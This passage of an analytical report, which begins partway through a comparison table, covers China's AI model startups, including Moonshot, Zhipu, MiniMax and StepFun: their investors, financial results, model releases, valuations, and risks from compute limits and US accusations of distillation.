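| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Alibaba, Tencent, the games company miHoYo | Consumer apps, largely for users abroad | Listed; sells mostly to businesses and developers |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, HSG | The Kimi chatbot and the models behind it | Has filed for a Hong Kong listing; valued at $50 billion |
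| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | Shanghai government funds, Tencent, Qiming | General models and consumer apps | Puts models in phones and cars; planning to list |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi | General models, with a business serving finance | Medical AI; may list in 2027 |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | Lee's firm Sinovation Ventures, Alibaba | Very large general models | Smaller, cheaper models |

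### Alibaba as Moonshot's investor and rival

Alibaba and Tencent have invested in most of the six while building models of their own. The clearest example is Moonshot, in which Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for a stake of roughly 36%. Later funding rounds have presumably diluted that stake, but Moonshot's value has risen so fast that Alibaba must have a large paper profit. Moonshot was valued at $10 billion in January 2026 and $18 billion by April (Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*). In July it was closing one round at $31.5 billion and arranging another at up to $50 billion (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*). Its valuation had reached $50 billion by September.

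Alibaba's Qwen models compete directly with Moonshot's Kimi models. Developers can download models from both families, and both companies run chatbots. If a customer leaves Qwen for Kimi, Alibaba loses a sale but its Moonshot shares may become more valuable, so the investment looks like insurance. Alibaba is still competing hard, and its capital spending reached 123 billion yuan ($17 billion) in 2025, which Gordon says contributed to a 66% fall in its net income.

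Moonshot has taken money from several companies that compete with it and with each other. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Tencent as another investor and Meituan as a backer of Moonshot's May round, which raised more than $2 billion. Meituan has its own large model, LongCat-2.0. Having rival shareholders may protect Moonshot, because none of them would want another to control it.

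Tencent has also backed StepFun, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*. In 2023 it joined Alibaba and Xiaomi in a $300 million investment in Baichuan, according to Enki AI's *Baichuan Intelligence AI Infrastructure Strategy 2026*. But Tencent competes with the startups too, through WeChat, which has more than a billion monthly users. In March 2026 it launched ClawBot, a contact in the app that carries out tasks for users through the AI agent OpenClaw.

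### The narrowing of early 2025

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory attached to a Chinese hedge fund, is neither one of the six startups nor a large platform. In early 2025 its V3 and R1 models matched American ones, and anyone could download them. DeepSeek said it had trained them on a tiny budget. Startups whose models were no better struggled to explain why customers should pay for them or why investors should fund the next ones.

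In January 2025 Lee announced that 01.AI would give up pre-training models with a trillion parameters and concentrate on smaller, faster models that it could sell, TechNode reported. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. DeepSeek released R1 the same month, so Lee may already have decided that the cost was too high.

Baichuan's retreat took longer. On 3 March it dissolved its team for financial customers, whose members signed departure agreements the same day, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan shifts focus to core business* (2025). The company had already developed an AI paediatrician with Beijing Children's Hospital, and in April Wang wrote in an open letter that Baichuan would concentrate on medicine. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) describes this as an attempt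 to survive in an industry that DeepSeek had transformed.

Baichuan has survived as a medical company. Wang said in January 2026 that it had 3 billion yuan in cash and could list as early as 2027 (TMTPost, *Baichuan Intelligence Founder Signals Possible 2027 IPO*, 2026). But he expected AI in healthcare to mature more slowly than in other fields.

In March 2025, between the two retreats, Lee predicted that China's model developers would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. He thought DeepSeek had the most momentum, and he observed that investors were moving from expensive foundation models to applications and infrastructure. Lee knew the costs first-hand, but he also had an interest in the forecast because it made his own withdrawal look wise.

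Lee put DeepSeek first, so he was not predicting that only the large platforms would survive. He was right that some of the six would stop competing. He seems to have underestimated how much money investors would still give the others, and how quickly a startup could catch up with DeepSeek. He may still be right about the number of survivors, since his forecast, as TechNode reported it, had no date.

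### Zhipu and MiniMax go public

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, less than a year after Lee's forecast. For 2025, MiniMax reported revenue of $79 million, up 159%, with about 70% of it from overseas, and an adjusted net loss of $250 million. Zhipu reported revenue of 724 million yuan ($105 million), up 132%, and a total loss of 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million). The two losses aren't directly comparable because an adjusted loss leaves out items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments.

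The interim results allow a fairer comparison. The Zhipu figures below come from Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), and the MiniMax figures come from Bu Shuqing's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*. Some of the 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates in these articles.

| | Zhipu, first half 2025 | Zhipu, first half 2026 | MiniMax, first half 2025 | MiniMax, first half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
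| Revenue | 190 million yuan | 950 million yuan | $30 million | $117 million |
| Research and development | 1.6 billion yuan | 2.1 billion yuan | $124 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan | $402 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan | $139 million | $293 million |
| Gross margin | 50% | 26.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |

MiniMax's shares rose after it reported a smaller net loss, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss*. On an adjusted basis, however, both companies lost more than they had a year earlier, and MiniMax lost more in six months than in the whole of 2025.

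Losses shrank relative to revenue. Zhipu's adjusted loss fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1 yuan for each yuan of revenue, and MiniMax's from about $4.60 to $2.50 for each dollar. But growth isn't yet covering the cost of research. Zhipu's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan, while its research spending rose by about 540 million.

Sales seem to have accelerated since June. Zhipu's managers said its API platform had reached annualised revenue of $1.6 billion by the end of August, up from $1 billion in early July. They multiplied August's revenue by twelve, so the company took in roughly 900 million yuan that month, almost as much as in the first half of the year. MiniMax's annualised revenue passed $800 million in August, according to iFeng's *上半年收入超去年全年* (2026). Investors can't tell from either number what the company will earn over a full year, because customers who pay by use can leave at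 any time.

Zhipu's share price shows how unsure investors are. The company sold shares at HK$116.20 in January. The price reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, valuing Zhipu at more than HK$1 trillion, but had fallen to HK$1,195 by the close on 31 August. The company was then worth HK$556 billion (about $71 billion), still more than ten times its value at the offer price.

Another startup's model release was one cause of the fall. Zhipu's shares lost 40% in two days when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). A month earlier, Zhipu's own GLM-5.2 had drawn wide attention.

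### Moonshot from Kimi K2 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in July 2025, four months after Lee left the company out of his forecast. K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 followed. Users of Composer 2, a coding model from the American startup Cursor, discovered that Cursor had built it on K2.5 without saying so. A Cursor co-founder later admitted that the omission was "a miss". Cursor had access to American models but evidently found K2.5, a free Chinese model, good enough to build on.

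Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and can work with images and up to a million tokens at once. Moonshot said it performed close to Anthropic's Fable 5, perhaps the most powerful public model at the time, and Arena.AI's independent ranking placed it first. Nvidia, the American AI chipmaker, lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors reconsidered whether American companies could stay ahead by spending more on computing.

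In October, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which it made by training K3 further. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and open-weight rivals from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), called it the best model with downloadable weights and estimated that it was about three months behind the best closed models.

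Much less is known about Moonshot's finances. It told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $300 million in June, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its $50 billion valuation is more than 160 times that figure, though K3 has probably raised revenue since. Moonshot has filed confidentially for a listing, which should clarify its finances, and hopes to raise $3 billion. The listing is expected in early 2027, according to *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (Euronews, 2026).

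### StepFun's route through phones and cars

StepFun gets less attention than the other three startups that still make general models. Its chatbot isn't among China's ten most-used AI apps, and the company has stopped promoting its role-playing app. It puts its models into other companies' products instead. DoNews reports that the models run on 42 million devices, including phones from Oppo, Honor and ZTE. The carmaker Geely wants to put StepFun's technology in more than a million vehicles, according to Asia Tech Review's *Infrastructure specialist StepFun is China’s next AI IPO contender*.

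DoNews argues that this is safer than selling an API, since developers can easily switch to the cheapest one, while a phone maker can't so easily replace a model built into its hardware. But steadier customers may also mean slower growth. StepFun's revenue was nearly 500 million yuan in 2025, about two-thirds of Zhipu's. StepFun expects about 1.2 billion yuan in 2026, but Zhipu's API now brings in almost that much in six weeks.

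Investors still gave StepFun over 20 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026. The investors included ZTE and two large contract phone manufacturers, Huaqin and Longcheer. iFeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请* (2026) said in June that StepFun was about to apply for a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of up to $12 billion.

### Why the startups might last

The startups' best selling point is that their models are good and cheap. A million tokens of output from Fable cost $50 in July, compared with $15 from Kimi K3 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Kimi and GLM. In one week of July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. That figure includes models from Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. OpenRouter's customers are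 mostly developers looking for a good deal, so the share in the wider market is probably much lower.

Sales abroad matter because the large platforms have less of an advantage there: an American developer buying tokens doesn't care which app is popular in China. MiniMax's overseas revenue more than tripled in a year, to $71 million. Its revenue in mainland China grew even faster, from under $9 million to $46 million, so it is also growing in the platforms' home market.

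Open weights help a small company become known and let foreign customers use its models without sending data to China. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of the revenue if they host Kimi, which would recover some of the income it gives up by releasing the weights. Zhipu and Alibaba have kept some recent models closed, at least at first, and may have decided that they were giving away too much.

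The platforms' biggest advantage is in consumer apps. ByteDance's Doubao had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday, and in March 2026 the three most popular AI apps were Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. The startups would be in serious trouble if chatbots were the main business, but coding and other paid work have become more important. MiniMax has moved away from consumers, whom the platforms can reach most easily, and now gets about 80% of its annualised revenue from businesses, up from about 30% a year earlier.

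### Why they might not

The startups need to keep raising money, because a good model doesn't stay ahead for long. GLM-5.2 led for about a month. A company that skips a model generation to save money could lose its API customers. Alibaba can cover training costs from its other businesses, but Zhipu and MiniMax depend on investors, and Moonshot probably does too. Gordon points out that venture capital is scarcer in China than in the United States, partly because many foreign investors are wary of regulators on both sides. The Hong Kong stock market has made up for this so far, but the startups might raise less there after another 60% fall.

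Computing power is also scarce. American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, and demand for Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's capacity. A startup that can't serve all its customers loses revenue just when its model is most popular. Chinese chips may ease the shortage. MiniMax's founder, Yan, said in August that a large cluster of them would soon be running, and Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors. The large platforms can use these chips too, and can afford more of them.

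American politics could do more damage than either. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

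Sources disagree about how much Chinese models owe to distillation, which means training on the output of other models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could slow Moonshot down by blocking its access to their models, and the quality of Moonshot's models would be a weaker reason to expect the company to last.

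The accusation could hurt sales even if it is exaggerated. Congress is already questioning Airbnb and Cursor about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb replied that it uses only a few, all of them open-source and run by approved American providers. The models stay in use this way, but the American providers keep what customers pay unless they have agreed to share it with the developers.
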